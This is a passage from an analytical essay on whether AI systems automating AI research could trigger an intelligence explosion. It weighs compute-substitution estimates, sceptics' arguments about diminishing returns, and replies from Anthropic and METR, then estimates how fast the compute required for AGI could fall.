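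The result depends almost entirely on how compute is measured. When Whitfill and Wu counted operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute and an explosion is possible. They then counted near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of full-sized training runs that a company's research compute could support. Training runs had grown so much that each experiment was becoming more expensive relative to wages, yet companies kept paying for them. On this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

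The second approach seems more realistic in one respect, since a method that works in a tiny network may fail in a large one, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include sales and office staff. With 27 observations of this quality, neither estimate is strong enough to rule an explosion in or out.

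Better judgment could also make up for scarce compute. If researchers can learn reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of a full run, they can run a thousand times as many on the same computers. Whitfill and Wu note that this doesn't affect their conclusion if the factor of a thousand stays fixed. But a model that keeps getting better at choosing and interpreting small experiments would raise that factor. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in Anthropic's test of next steps is a hint of this, although the test didn't measure how much compute the better choices would have saved. Such gains can't continue indefinitely, because some improvements appear only in large runs.

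Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered experimental compute or how close Anthropic might be to a limit.

### Losses at each step

The sceptics accept that AI helps with AI research, but doubt that the help compounds. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that an explosion needs a closed loop in which each model improves its successor by more than the last one did, and obstacles do not grow. He expects each of these conditions to hold only in part. He thinks that as developers add agents and compute, more of the work will be repetitive or wasted, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

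Lambert's main concern is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering one number, such as a model's prediction error on a test set. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and training a good model means improving many things at once without making any of them worse. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He thinks the best researchers are the ones who can make many good ideas work together.

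He also borrows an argument from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who thought that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Allen's evidence included the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor guide to AI research, where the compute needed for a given result has fallen at least threefold a year. But developers have also greatly increased their staff and spending over that time, so ideas could be getting harder to find even though the rate has held steady.

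The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam made a more mathematical version of the objection in 2014. He argued that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard, so an AI that improved itself would take longer and longer for each step. If "hard" refers to total research effort, and an AI's research output is proportional to its intelligence, his claim is equivalent to r being below 1. Naam had no measurement of r either. He also left out copying. More efficient software gives a developer more AI researchers as well as better ones.

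Anthropic gives the most direct reply to Lambert. It argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. It says Claude is already good at this. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgment, people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions while Claude does the rest, so each person would oversee far more work. Anthropic acknowledges it is unclear whether current training methods could produce that judgment. It also considers that progress could level off because judgment can't be trained or because chips and power run short, but thinks this is unlikely.

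METR's assessment, published eight months after Lambert's essay, partly supports this reply. If METR is right about why Anthropic's pace doubled, waste did not cancel most of the benefit from AI. But the evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, which Lambert expected AI to master. It is much weaker evidence about making many improvements work together. A single doubling also fits his straight line reasonably well, because the line could have become steeper. A second doubling in 2027, without a matching increase in experimental compute, would be much harder for him to explain.

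### The effect on the compute requirement

Even without an explosion, the loop can reduce the compute that AGI needs. Suppose AGI would take 10^27 FLOP with the best methods of late 2026. At the threefold annual improvement that Epoch AI estimates for pretraining, it would take 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year later. If methods improve two to three times as fast as before, as Cotra infers, the requirement would instead fall by a factor of 9 (3^2) to 27 (3^3) over the year. AGI would then take between 4 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly two to five times what GPT-4 used. A requirement ten times too high for Cannell's range could thus fall within it in about a year.

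That would make his forecast for a single training run more accurate, even though he thought there was little left to discover about software. The run in this example is small only because AI and human researchers discovered a great deal, which required large amounts of compute. A small group with enough chips for the final run could not have produced the same AGI unless it already knew the methods.

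The loop is harder to reconcile with his claim that networks mostly improve themselves automatically. When Claude designs a better training method, only a later model benefits, after people have approved the experiments and paid for a new run. If AI eventually made all those decisions, the process would be automatic in that it needed no people. It would still work by deliberately redesigning the learning system, which is the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky had in mind.
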